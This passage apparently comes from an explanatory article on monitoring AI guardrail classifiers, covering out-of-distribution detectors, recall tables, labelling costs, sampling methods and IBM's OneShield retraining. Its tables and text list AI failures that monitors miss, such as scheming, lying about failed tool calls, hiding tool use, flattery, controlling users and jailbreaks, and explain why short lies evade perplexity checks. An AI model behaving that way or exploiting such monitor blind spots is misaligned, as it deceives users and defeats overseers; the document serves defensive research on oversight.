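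An alarm on scores might miss this failure if the cap was already in place when the operator collected the reference. Counting blank answers directly is more reliable. The operator can then retry those items with a higher cap or send them to another classifier.

### Detectors of unfamiliar conversations

Another type of method warns when an individual conversation doesn't resemble the training data. This is hard to test on commercial guard models because outsiders can't be sure what their training data contained. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations and kept seven types of failure out of the data. They judged whole conversations and set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe ones.

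They combined the guard models with two detectors of unfamiliar text. One uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, after fine-tuning the language model on safe conversations. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's activations and those of safe training conversations:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the conversation's list of activations, μ is the average for safe conversations, and Σ describes how the activations normally vary together. A difference from μ counts more in directions where safe conversations vary little.

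The final score adds a multiple of the detector's score to the guard model's. Feng and colleagues chose the largest multiple that didn't reduce recall on familiar harm. These are the recall figures for guard models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

| Type of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
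| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance and to 45.7% with both detectors. Those averages include familiar harm. Over the seven unfamiliar types alone, recall rose by about the same amount, from 31.3% to 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39.2% with both detectors, but even the best combination missed about three fifths of unfamiliar failures.

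The detectors helped most with jailbreaks and barely helped with deception about tools. Every tool call in the training data was safe and succeeded, so the guard model had no examples of a chatbot lying about a failed call. Perplexity didn't help either, because a short false statement has little effect on the average perplexity of a long conversation.

Using a larger guard model was a poor substitute for adding these detectors. In another model family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with detectors had average recall at least as high as that of a guard model about 20 times its size without them.

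Detectors of unfamiliar text also flag unfamiliar text that is harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, but adding a detector based on Mahalanobis distance raised the false-positive rate to 98.4%. Including 20 safe Swahili conversations in the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6% without reducing average recall. The fix is easy once someone has noticed the problem and confirmed that the new conversations are harmless. An operator could add such examples before launching in a new country.

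### The cost of checking with labels

Labels are the only direct way to check accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues simulated embedding drift and found that a classifier made errors with high confidence. They recommend checking the classifier against labelled data with every model update. Labelling a few hundred flagged examples is enough to check precision, but checking recall takes many more labels.

At the 0.445% base rate in IBM's logs, finding 100 harmful items by random sampling takes

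100 / 0.00445 ≈ 22,500 labels

At a minute per label, that is 375 hours of work. If the classifier flagged 90 of the 100 harmful items, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 0.059

The estimated recall is 90%, give or take about six percentage points. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels, or about 90,000.

Detecting a decline is harder still, because the measurements before and after it both have errors. If an operator labels 22,500 items before an update and another 22,500 after it, and true recall falls from 90% to 80%, the difference would be statistically significant only about half the time.

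Language models can provide some of the labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that combines a few human labels with many from a model. The general idea is to use the human labels to correct the model's bias. For example, if the model's labels imply that the classifier's error rate is 3%, but they understate the rate by one percentage point on the items that people checked, the corrected rate is 4%.

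In a question-answering test, the true error rate passed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method without the model's labels, so the model's labels shortened the delay by only about an eighth. The combined method's alarm responds to real errors, and false alarms stayed below the target.

### Choosing items by score

An operator can find more harmful items per label by sampling high-scoring items more often. The operator then weights each labelled item by the number of items it represents, as with a random sample of unflagged replies.

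*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compares ways to choose which items to label when monitoring a classifier. Importance sampling chooses items with a probability based on their score. Stratified sampling divides the items into groups and takes a fixed share of the labels from each. On a private dataset where a classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 labels chosen by importance sampling were as useful as about 2,100 chosen at random. When the two methods were combined, 500 labels were as useful as about 3,200 random ones.

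If the same reduction in labels applied to a guardrail, checking recall might take 3,600 to 5,400 labels instead of 22,500. This is only a rough guide, because Marsigli and Lopez de Haro estimated the overall error rate, not recall, and didn't test guardrails. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) provides more direct evidence about recall, though its text classifier has a very different purpose. Sampling 60 texts from each of ten groups reduced the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

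The savings depend on the quality of the scores. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling, although combining it with stratified sampling did better. Guard models' misplaced confidence could reduce the savings in the same way.

Suppose a classifier flags the top 2% of 100,000 messages, and harmful messages are distributed as follows:

| Group | Messages | Harmful messages | Labels | Harmful messages found, on average |
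|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Next highest scores | 8,000 | 45 | 1,000 | 5.6 |
| Lowest scores | 90,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.1 |

Labeling these 3,000 messages would uncover about 157 harmful ones, compared with 13 in a random sample of the same size. The classifier's true recall is 300 out of 445, or 67%. But about a third of the time, the 1,000 messages labeled from the lowest group would include no harmful ones. The operator would then estimate recall at about 87% and might see no reason to act. If they included one, it would count as 90 harmful messages and lower the estimate to about 69%.

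Evasive wording can create this situation. Using a different model to choose items can help, as it did in the study of the mental health chatbot Ash. A random sample of the remaining items is still necessary because both models may miss the same ones.

### Updating a classifier with limited human review

*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM periodically updates the detectors in its OneShield guardrail system using real traffic. People review only what the current detector flags among more than 156 million logged prompts and replies. The confirmed false alarms help train the next version, as they did for the system's self-harm detector, the one from IBM's logs.

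This keeps human work low by ignoring nearly all of the traffic. The original detector flagged 0.53% of messages in the labelled sample. At that rate, it would flag about 830,000 of the 156 million records, still too many for people to review individually.

Zhang and Ren described adding only harmless messages to the training data, and didn't explain why retraining raised recall from 36% to 93%. DeLuca and colleagues, who report the same test results, write that the training data also included confirmed self-harm messages from the logs. These real examples of what the detector was meant to find could easily have raised recall.

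But the reviewers saw only flagged messages, so they never saw the self-harm messages that the original detector missed. Adding a random sample of unflagged messages to each round would let the operator measure how many are missed, though because such messages are so rare, the sample would supply few new self-harm examples for training.

IBM also used OneShield on contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project that lets the public submit training examples for language models. The detectors flagged possible violations of the project's rules and held the submissions until a team of about ten people had checked them. The team confirmed violations in about 100 of more than 1,200 submissions (8.25%). DeLuca and colleagues don't report how many flags the team rejected or how many violations the detectors missed, so precision and recall are unknown.

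In Sandoval and Topcu's method, the operator waits for an alarm before labelling fresh items and retraining the correction layer. The new layer goes into use only if, on separate labelled items, its recall and its rate of wrongly blocked items are close to their levels before the shift. If it fails, the operator labels more items and tries again until the budget runs out.

In the test, retraining the layer was enough in 79 of 100 cases, or 87 when the only limit was the amount of data available. A language model supplied the labels, so human reviewers might get different results. After each successful repair, the system resets the alarm's reference to include the new kind of traffic, so that the alarm doesn't keep going off for a change the operator has already dealt with.
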